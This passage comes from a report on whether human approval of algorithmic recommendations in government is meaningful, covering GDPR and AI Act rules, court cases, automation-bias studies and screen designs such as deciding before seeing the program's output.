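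A later ruling, from February 2025, makes some of that evidence easier to obtain. According to Rijo, the court required organisations to explain the procedure and principles they had actually applied. They must also put any claim of trade secrecy before a regulator or court instead of using it to refuse an answer. An agency that must be able to explain a score to an applicant would find it hard to justify withholding that explanation from its own officials.

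In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 through automated decisions about its drivers. An association representing more than 170 of them had complained in France, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, CNIL. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those of drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all.

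The suspected frauds included unnecessary detours to increase the fare, according to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026). A person who looked at a flagged trip might have noticed that a road was closed. Uber is appealing the fine, which it calls disproportionate, and says its current policies include human review.

No employee had approved the deactivations in the Uber case, so it does not show how much an employee would have had to do to meet the threshold. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the Dutch authority's consultation draft of March 2025 required human assessors to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. A fine as large as Uber's may worry governments less than companies, because the GDPR lets each member state decide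 whether its regulator can fine public bodies.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

An official can only give a recommendation real thought if the system makes that possible. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). These people must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system.

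Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Developers must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency, especially when the system provides recommendations. This is a modest requirement, and a developer might argue that a warning on the log-in screen satisfies it. An official with two hundred files could read that warning every morning and still approve everything. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the focus on developers because it does not adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. It adds that a duty to make people aware of something is hard to enforce.

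Article 26 requires agencies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 does not oblige an official to override a wrong result, or even to look for one. It comes closest with remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

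None of these duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the systems most relevant here. These are systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

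The rules generally do not apply to systems already in use on that date until someone changes their design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A government that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied. Article 14 might never apply to Halina's program, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

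### Risk scores and human review in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, so defendants and applicants have had to rely on constitutional rights. The best-known case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors charged Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but admitted or did not contest two lesser charges.

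The defendant's sentencing report included high scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending by comparing a person with similar people. The judge cited the scores among other factors, refused probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company kept its method secret, so he could not challenge the score, and because the program took his gender into account. The court rejected his challenge because the judge had relied on other, independent factors, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. But it barred judges from using such scores to determine how severe a sentence is, and said they should explain that a score is only one of many factors, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers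 gender* (2016).

It is hard to say when a score is not determinative. If the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it, the judge could have left it out, but if the sentence would have been shorter, the score determined part of it. The most workable reading is that the judge's other reasons must be enough on their own to support the sentence. An appeal court can check that because judges give reasons, but it cannot know what the judge would have done without the score.

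The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that the restriction would change much. He told ProPublica, in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, that a high score would still make a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison, all else being equal. Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) reports that Wisconsin had not completed its own study of whether COMPAS predictions were accurate in the state. That would be a serious gap in what the judge knew, by Huq's standard.

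Loomis had a hearing, a lawyer and a judge who explained the sentence, but people who apply for benefits often have none of these. AI systems now affect tens of millions of low-income Americans, including through decisions about food assistance and disability payments, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026).

A few states have begun to legislate. Montana's House Bill 178, enacted in 2025, requires state and local governments to have a human in a responsible position review certain decisions and recommendations that AI systems produce. An agency cannot avoid this duty by saying that the program only makes recommendations. But the protection depends on what counts as a review, and an official who glances at a result for ten seconds may believe they have reviewed it. California's rules on automated decisions,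 which start to apply in January 2027, are part of its consumer privacy law and bind businesses, not state agencies.

### Sixty approvals in an hour

Lawyers in these countries would argue about different provisions, but most of their questions about an official's approval would concern the same five things.

| What the official needs | What to ask | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority to depart | Can the official reject the recommendation? | ICO draft guidance, Article 14 |
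| Access to the facts | Can the official see the original evidence as well as the program's result? | Tameside, ICO draft guidance |
| Knowledge of the system's limits | Does the official know what the program measures and where it tends to fail? | Huq, Article 14 |
| Time | Can the official read what the case requires before the decision takes effect? | Implied by the other requirements |
| Evidence of actual consideration | Does a record show what the official looked at and why they agreed? | ICO draft guidance, Loomis |

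Daniel, an invented official, approves 60 recommendations in one hour, including Halina's. He spends an average of one minute on each.

Daniel's job description lets him change any level, so he seems to have the authority he needs. If a manager had to agree to every change, Daniel would have less authority than he seems to, because he could approve a recommendation alone but not reject one.

Whether Daniel has the facts depends on the error. If the clerk entered 4 correctly and the program misapplied the rule, his screen shows a 4 beside a recommendation of $150, and he can compare that with the regulation in a few seconds. If the clerk misread the 4 as a 1, the recommendation agrees with the entry, and Daniel can find the mistake only by checking the original form. He can do that in a minute if he can open the form from his desk, but if he can't, having more time would not help.

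His knowledge of the program matters most in the first version. If the agency has told him that the program mishandles people who need help on exactly four days, he will notice the 4. Otherwise he may assume that the programmers understood the regulation better than he does.

None of these laws sets a minimum review time, and an average of one minute does not prove that Daniel failed to think. If 50 of the cases were simple and took him 30 seconds each, he had three and a half minutes for each of the other ten. That could be a sensible way to work. The agency should be able to tell from its log whether he did this. If every approval took almost exactly a minute, he probably did not adjust his effort to the case, and if he selected all 60 and approved them with one click at 9:58, he did not consider them individually.

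The log may be the only evidence, and a standard sentence saying that Daniel considered all the material proves little when it appears 60 times. A note of the fact he relied on, such as "form says 4 days", takes a few seconds to write and would probably have made him notice the error in Halina's case.

If the log shows that Daniel never opened a file, a British agency would struggle to show meaningful human involvement under the ICO's draft. It would have to give Halina the Article 22C safeguards and would need a legal basis for making an automated decision with her health data. An agency in the EU would need a law that authorised the automated decision. An English court might also find that Daniel took no reasonable steps to answer the question he had to answer under the regulation. None of this would raise her to $230 by itself, but she could insist that a human look at her case.

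If the log instead shows that Daniel opened Halina's form and spent three minutes on it, the law will probably treat the $150 as his own decision, even though he missed the 4. Halina would then have to challenge his mistake through an ordinary review or appeal.

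## How often officials correct a wrong output

In the last version of the example, Daniel opened Halina's form, spent three minutes on it and still missed the 4. The power to override a program helps her little if most officials would miss it too. Researchers have measured how people respond to a program's mistakes since the 1990s, and several governments have records of how often their staff depart from a program's results. The findings seem to contradict each other. People followed most of the wrong outputs in some settings and caught many of them in others, and sometimes they rejected an output because of who the case was about.

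### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

The usual starting point is an aviation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). *Does automation bias decision-making?* compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today (2000). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

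Each student completed eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the correct button when the aircraft passed a marked point or when a gauge entered its red zone, where it stayed for only ten seconds. Half the students had a program that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the program could make mistakes but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

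On six of the 100 events, the program gave no prompt. Students with the program missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six, the program gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions, or about 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. In a second experiment, with 144 students, they followed an average of 3.25 out of six.

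Psychologists call it a commission error when someone follows a wrong instruction, and an omission error when someone misses a problem that the program did not flag. An official who approves $150 with a 4 on the screen makes a commission error, and one who leaves Halina's form closed because the screen shows no warning makes an omission error.

The students underestimated the program. They thought on average that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. An official could likewise doubt a program and still treat checking the facts as the program's job.

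The program also improved the students' overall accuracy, with those who had it responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not. An agency that measured only total accuracy would have seen this improvement, but would not have noticed that its staff had become much worse at spotting the events the program missed.

These error rates are probably higher than those in most office work, because an official can set a file aside and does not have to operate a joystick at the same time. Still, the experiment shows that people can follow a wrong instruction even when they know the program is fallible and have the right answer in front of them.

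### Following experts and following stereotypes

The students might have deferred just as much to a human adviser. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this for public decisions in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw scores predicting how well the teachers would perform, and other information that cast doubt on the scores. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human experts had.

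In the first experiment, 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found the same in a second experiment with 904 people and a third with 1,345 civil servants. They concluded that they had no evidence of automation bias, by which they meant deferring more to a computer than to a human. These results do not rule out automation bias in the wider sense of giving a computer's output too much weight, because someone who gives too much weight to every score will treat both advisers alike. It makes little difference to Halina whether an official would also have believed a human who recommended $150.

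The second experiment also tested whether participants followed advice more readily when it fit a stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to act on an unfavourable score when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority, whether the score came from an algorithm or an expert.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The participants may also have learned from it which answers would look bad in a survey, in which case the result is weaker evidence of how they treat real applicants.

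### Screeners who caught miscalculated scores

Better evidence that officials can catch errors in real cases comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on the child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each call. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that uses public records about the family to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the program labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a screener can decide against an investigation if a supervisor agrees.

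The county later discovered that the program had miscalculated some scores, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. Most scores were right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores the screeners saw and the decisions they made. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the program's introduction.

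Screeners did well when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation for almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated calls with scores that were too low led to county services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

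Screeners were less good at catching scores that were too high, and they investigated such calls noticeably less often only in the highest range. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those given that label by mistake. They rejected the other 43% of the mistaken labels, even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. Some of the investigations of wrongly labelled calls may have been justified for other reasons.

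A screener may fear leaving a child in danger more than sending an investigator to a family that doesn't need one, which could explain the difference. But an unnecessary investigation can frighten a family, so an agency should also count the errors that its staff are less good at catching.

A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the program should have calculated, not necessarily from the true risk to the child. The screeners may not have noticed the errors, since someone who ignored the score and listened carefully to the caller would have produced much the same pattern. The screeners as a group did take the program into account, since the share of the highest-risk calls they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after it arrived. But they may have paid little attention to it when the call itself was alarming.

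When screeners work around a wrong score without recognising it as wrong, it matters little to a child who gets help, but more to the county, because the screeners cannot report the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have discovered the problem if the program had displayed the data behind each score, although they might also have trusted that display and stopped looking at the original records.

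Unlike many officials, the screeners could open the county's records and see the correct information even when the program had used a zero, and they had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. Staff who join later and have only worked with a score may not do as well.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In Allegheny, researchers could recalculate the scores. Bail is harder to study, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Research on Kentucky's judges therefore shows how much a recommendation influences them, but not how often they correct a wrong one.

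Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011, a new policy required judges to consider the risk score and recommended that they not require defendants at low or moderate risk to post bail money to leave jail before trial. Judges could reject the recommendation, and they often did. If they had always followed it, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%.

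*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) looked at what judges ordered and found that the recommendation had a much larger effect than these figures suggest. After the policy began, judges decided not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants 50% more often than before. Some of this increase came from judges who had previously ignored the scores and now had to consider them. After allowing for that, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

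The two sets of figures measure different things. A defendant who pays money bail is also released, so a judge who stops setting it does not always change who gets out of jail.

Albright found that lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges who had no previous convictions, pending cases or other risk factors, even though judges hardly needed a score to see that these defendants were low risk. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the responsibility with whoever designed it.

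The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, since judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted. If Albright is right, though, officials sometimes defer because approving seems safer, not because they are inattentive or trust the program too much. They may even suspect that the result is wrong.

Albright found that judges also departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Albright's earlier work on Kentucky found that the racial gap grew because judges in whiter counties followed the program more and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Some of these overrides may have been based on facts that the scores left out, but the overrides still meant that Black defendants benefited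 less from the recommendations.

Overrides also don't necessarily make bail decisions more accurate. In a different American bail system, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they relied more on relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events.

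Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) conducted one of the few direct tests of how judges respond to wrong recommendations, using mistakes that people had made when calculating recommended sentences under Maryland's guidelines. According to Albright, mistakenly high or low recommendations changed the sentences that judges imposed. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges were more likely to follow a mistake when it favoured someone convicted of a violent offence, and tended to discount recommendations that were too severe. Because people made these errors, the study supports Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's finding that deference is not limited to computers.

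### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

In 2014 Poland began using a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The program used 24 pieces of information. Eight, such as age and gender, came from registration, and a clerk chose the other 16 from fixed lists during an interview. For the main obstacle to returning to work, the clerk had to match the person's answer to one of 22 options. About 30% of people ended up in the third profile, for those with the most serious difficulties, and in practice job centres offered them little.

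Clerks could reject the program's choice but rarely did. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, and later research still put corrections below 4%. These low rates don't prove that the program was accurate, because many staff accepted its results while thinking it was no good. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change.

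AlgorithmWatch attributes this mostly to a lack of time, but also to clerks' fear of their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The software also made agreeing easier, because clerks had to give a justification only when they rejected its result. As in Kentucky, following the program was safer for the person making the decision.

In many offices the computer effectively decided, while in others clerks treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. Some clerks also got the profile they wanted by choosing different answers to the questions. The official override rate does not include these hidden overrides, which Australia's aged care system may also encourage. The Polish ministry worried about manipulation by the unemployed and advised staff to hide the questionnaire and its answer options from them, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

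It is also unclear what a correct profile would have been. The law required help appropriate to a person's needs, but the ministry had adjusted the formula so that 60% of people would fall into the middle profile and 20% into each of the others. It later changed these shares to 70% and 15%. The program could therefore apply its formula correctly and still give someone a profile that did not match their needs, and a clerk who compared the answers with the formula would have found nothing to correct.

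Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third profile. They had no right to challenge the computer's result or demand human intervention, so correcting a wrong result depended largely on a clerk's willingness to override it. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified the data in a statute instead of leaving this to the government. The government then decided to scrap the system by December 2019.

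Spain's police use a program called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a set of questions about the case, and the program estimates the risk of another attack, which determines how much protection the police provide. Officers may raise the estimated risk level but not lower it. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the program's level in 95% of cases.

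Part of that figure reflects the rule against lowering the level, because a case is recorded as an agreement even if the officer thinks the program has overestimated the risk. The more serious concern is that officers accept levels that are too low. According to a 2024 report in *The New York Times*, a judicial review of 98 killings found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Officers evidently missed some dangerous cases. But the review covered only women who had been killed, so it cannot show how often the program underestimates risk or how many other women were safer because an officer raised their level.

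### Fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to identify supposed fraud by claimants. For almost two years, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without any human involvement. The agency later reviewed 62,784 of these findings and announced the results in 2017. Of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone, 85% were wrong. Of the other 22,589, in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong.

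The agency did not assign cases at random, so human involvement may not be the reason errors were halved. Staff may have received cases with clearer evidence of fraud, or their involvement may have been too slight to influence the result. The review also covered only findings of fraud, so it would not include corrections in which an employee looked at a suspected case and cleared the claimant.

Staff could therefore have acted in very different ways and still produced the 44% figure. Suppose that 85 of every 100 suspected cases that reached them were wrong, as in the automated group, and that staff cleared only innocent people. They would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 innocent claimants for 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong. If only 44 of every 100 cases were wrong to begin with, staff could have approved all 100 and produced the same figure.

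Even on the most favourable account, nearly 10,000 people were falsely found to have committed fraud in cases where a member of staff had taken part. An agency that cites human involvement as a safeguard should have to show more than that staff took part.

### Newer experiments with professionals

Critics of human oversight had more evidence by the time the EU was negotiating its AI Act. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) described an online experiment in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect recommendations. He argued that governments should rely on human overseers only in settings where there is proof that they prevent harm.

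In a much larger study since then, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

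About a third of the professionals worked without a program. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" program that used gender and nationality. It favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" program that left out both characteristics. The researchers told the professionals which program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

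The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory program as the fair one, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when the program clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a program's advice even when it is good.

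The recommendations still influenced the outcome. Professionals without a program tended to favour women, those with the fair program favoured neither sex, and those with the generic program tended to favour men. The generic program also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair program did not reduce bias over nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with or without a program.

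The overrides were not aimed at the discriminatory recommendations, but an agency with these results might have thought that oversight was working because its staff rejected recommendations so often. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. In later interviews with 13 participants, some asked for better guidance on when to override. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which is worrying if the employer also chose the program.

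Only a few euros were at stake for each person, and a professional would have more to consider about a real applicant than six characteristics in a table. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the direction of people's choices than about how often an official would follow a program at work.

Language models raise a further concern because they can support a wrong answer with a fluent explanation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. All the doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared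 with 84.9% for the other doctors.

Some of that difference may have arisen because the second group had good advice, rather than because the first group followed bad advice. A third group without any recommendations would have helped to separate the two effects. Still, the result suggests that professional training and a course on AI do not make people immune to a model's mistakes, which agrees with the flight experiment of the 1990s. The Joint Research Centre's study adds more to the earlier findings, because it shows that people who often reject a program's advice can still absorb its bias.

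### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from what people could check. Allegheny's screeners had heard the call and could open the family's records. The students in the flight simulator also had accurate information, but only seconds to look at it while doing something else. A Kentucky judge could read about the alleged offence but could not check whether the defendant would return to court.

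How often officials correct a wrong output also depends on the kind of question the program answers. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias uses tasks whose answer a person could in principle find, such as whether a machine has a fault. Most research on algorithm aversion concerns predictions of what people will do. Any program that predicts behaviour will sometimes be wrong, and people who have seen it fail may stop relying on it even if it still predicts better than they do.

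The error in Halina's level is like the faulty machine's, because the answer is on her form and the main danger is that the official will not look. If the program had predicted whether she was likely to commit fraud, the official would have had no answer to look up. An override might then rest on a useful fact that the program lacked, or on a hunch or a stereotype. Evidence that people override predictions badly is therefore a weak reason to stop officials from correcting factual mistakes.

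Officials also consider what may happen to them afterwards. Kentucky's recommendation helped protect judges from blame for leniency, and Polish clerks feared getting into trouble if they overrode the program. Neither group needed to believe the program was right to follow it. This could also explain why experiments in which nobody can lose their job find less deference than some government records show.

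Whether officials correct an error also depends on its direction, but the pattern varies. Allegheny's screeners were better at catching scores that were too low, while Maryland's judges were more resistant to recommendations that were too severe. A single correction rate would not show this difference. For example, an agency's staff might reliably catch overpayments but almost never notice underpayments to people like Halina.

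The studies also differ in whether anyone knew which outputs were wrong.

| Setting | What people did | How anyone knew which outputs were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight simulator | Students followed about 65% of wrong instructions | The researchers planted the errors |
| Allegheny hotline | Screeners rejected 43% of wrong "mandatory" labels | Researchers recalculated the scores |
| Michigan fraud findings | Staff took part in findings of which 44% were wrong | The agency reviewed the findings later |
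| Kentucky bail | Judges made 30–40% more lenient decisions in borderline cases after the recommendation | Nobody could know |
| Polish job centres | Clerks at first changed just under 1% of profiles | Nobody checked the profiles against people's needs |
| Spanish police | Officers kept 95% of risk levels | Only the killings received a later review |

Nobody had established how many outputs were wrong in the systems with the lowest override rates, in Poland and Spain. A rate of 1% could mean that officials are careful and the program is accurate, that officials approve almost everything, or that they change the answers they enter until the program gives the result they want. The Polish job centres complained about the program, so their low rate did not reflect confidence in it, but their complaints do not establish how many profiles were wrong.

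## Working conditions that make an override usable

Clerks in Poland's job centres rarely rejected the program's profiles, partly because agreeing was quicker and safer. An agency can unintentionally undermine a legal power to override in this way through ordinary choices about screens, targets and forms.

### Halina's file in Daniel's day

Suppose Daniel, who approves the program's recommendations about allowances, has to finish 60 files in a seven-hour day, which gives him seven minutes for each. A clerk has misread the 4 on Halina's form as a 1, and the program recommends $150.

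Her file comes up at 10:20. The screen shows the recommended $150 next to a large "accept" button, and the entry below lists her as needing help one day a week. The recommendation is consistent with the entry, so nothing on the screen gives Daniel a reason to look further.

Halina's original form is in a separate records system, and finding it takes two minutes. If the scan is missing, Daniel has to ring her, which could use up all the time he has for her file. He might accept $150 even if he doesn't trust the program at all, because he can't search for 60 forms a day and this file looks ordinary.

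If he does find the form and sees the 4, he can still accept the recommendation with one click. To reject it, he has to pick a reason from a list, write an explanation and attach the form, which takes another ten minutes. Halina's file then takes 12 minutes instead of seven. His target counts finished files, whether right or wrong, so a correction looks like slow work in the office's figures.

The official's manager must then approve the change. She deals with these requests at the end of the day, so the file doesn't count towards his target of 60 files. She may also ask why he disagrees with the program, which she never does when he accepts a result. If she has refused his last two requests, he may not bother with a third.

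Daniel also has to consider what happens if he is wrong. An auditor who finds an overpayment will see his name on the override. If he leaves Halina on $150, probably nobody will ask him about it, and if somebody does, he can say he followed the recommendation. Some Kentucky judges may have reasoned in much the same way about bail.

Most of these obstacles have a sensible purpose. Explanations help the agency find faults, a manager's approval guards against favouritism, and targets shorten the wait for other applicants. But each obstacle makes Daniel less likely to correct Halina's level, and their effects compound. If he had an 80% chance of getting past each of the six (the screen, the missing form, the target, the explanation, the manager and the fear of blame), and the chances were independent, he would correct her level only about 26% of the time.

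### Accepting and rejecting in the Home Office's IPIC tool

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has a program with some of these features, called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It searches immigration records, including or excluding them according to written rules, and recommends which case an official should consider next and for what action. It lists the results in order of priority. Managers can narrow the results, and an official accepts or rejects each recommendation.

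The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the tool's user guides and training materials after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the ICO. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

The time limit for changing a decision may matter as much as the explanation. Officials have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance, so an official who hastily accepts a bad recommendation has less time to notice and undo the mistake. If the Home Office wanted to protect people from hasty enforcement, it would do better to allow more time for reversing acceptances than rejections.

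Bad data makes this problem more serious. According to Privacy International, immigration records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. A program could apply its rules perfectly to such a record and still recommend action against the wrong person. The official, like Daniel, would see a recommendation that matched the record.

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), on a dispute over documents that the Home Office had partly withheld, records the Home Office's position that IPIC only makes recommendations. The Home Office said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. After accepting a recommendation, staff must still enter the action in the main casework system for it to happen. The Home Office also said that it checks a random sample of the data behind each rule or feature every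 year.

The separate entry gives an official another chance to notice a mistake, and accepting a recommendation can lead to more work than rejecting it. The user guides therefore don't establish which choice takes longer overall. But only officials who reject a recommendation have to justify their choice to someone else. The absence of targets for acceptance also doesn't show how many cases officials must get through, and Privacy International worries about that kind of pressure, from targets and backlogs. The yearly check, as the Home Office described it, covers data and rules, so it would not show whether officials read the cases before accepting.

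The two sides also disagree about what the tool recommends. Privacy International says the training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets Europeans who lived in Britain before Brexit stay. The Home Office says that IPIC only suggests which case to progress, not whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO accepted that account and allowed the Home Office to keep the remaining passages secret. But the ICO was deciding a freedom of information dispute, so it did not need to test how carefully officials review the tool's recommendations.

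Privacy International raised that question in August 2025, in a complaint to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool that concerns the electronic monitoring of migrants. In *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, it argues that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, so some decisions may legally count as solely automated. The organization adds that migrants do not receive enough information to challenge how the tools use their data. Because officials can accept a recommendation without giving a reason, a migrant's lawyer may also find little in the file to examine.

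The complaint's page records no outcome. *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group (Chiusi, 2026), still listed IPIC in October 2026 among the tools the immigration system was trialling or using. The user guides date from 2024 or earlier, so the Home Office may have changed the screens since. Neither side has published how often officials reject a recommendation, or how often they should have rejected one. The guides are good evidence that the software made acceptance easier to defend, but they can't show how many wrong recommendations officials accepted as a result.

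### Deciding before the program does

The remedy with the best experimental support is to have officials record their own decision before seeing the program's. Daniel would open Halina's form, enter $230, and only then see the recommendation of $150. He would notice the disagreement at once, and would need a reason to abandon his own answer rather than a reason to doubt the program's.

Psychologists call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A doctor might have to work through a checklist, or name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the obvious one.

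In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions with 199 people. Participants chose which ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. Others had to ask for the suggestion or wait for it. For comparison, further groups saw the suggestion immediately with some explanation, or had no AI.

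People followed wrong suggestions less often with a forcing function than with an explanation alone, though many agencies would find it easier to add an explanation to the screen. The result makes sense in Halina's case, where an explanation that read "$150, because help is needed on one day" would accurately describe the program's reasoning and make the clerk's mistake look more convincing.

But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. An agency that let its staff choose between several screens after a short trial might therefore pick the least effective one. Complaints can also reflect real problems with a design. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, which extends this research to people reviewing an AI's plan for a piece of writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort, worsen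 performance and reduce trust.

Forcing functions most helped participants who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists measure as "need for cognition". This is a problem for an agency, because the officials most likely to approve everything may be the ones the extra step helps least.

The result may not carry over to Daniel's job, because participants chose ingredients for a few minutes and he decides allowances all year. After a month, he might enter $150 for everyone as his own view because he knows it is the usual answer. The main finding also covers forcing functions as a group, so it is weaker evidence for any particular one. Recording a view first helps Halina only if Daniel bases it on her form, because he will also arrive at $150 if he works from the clerk's entry.

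The drawback is mostly the time it takes. If forming his own view added three minutes to each file, it would take up three hours of Daniel's seven-hour day, and the agency might reasonably question why it had bought the program. Doing this for one file in five, chosen at random, would take 36 minutes. Buçinca and colleagues call for more research on the right amount and timing of forcing. An agency could start with the kinds of cases where mistakes do the most harm.

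### Showing what the program does not know

Daniel's screen could also show how weak the evidence for a recommendation is. A machine-learning program might show a range of likely scores instead of a single number. Halina's program follows fixed rules and produces no probabilities, but the screen could show that a clerk typed the number of days from a handwritten form and that nobody checked it. It could also display an image of the handwritten answer beside the entry, so that Daniel would see the 4 and the 1 together without searching another system.

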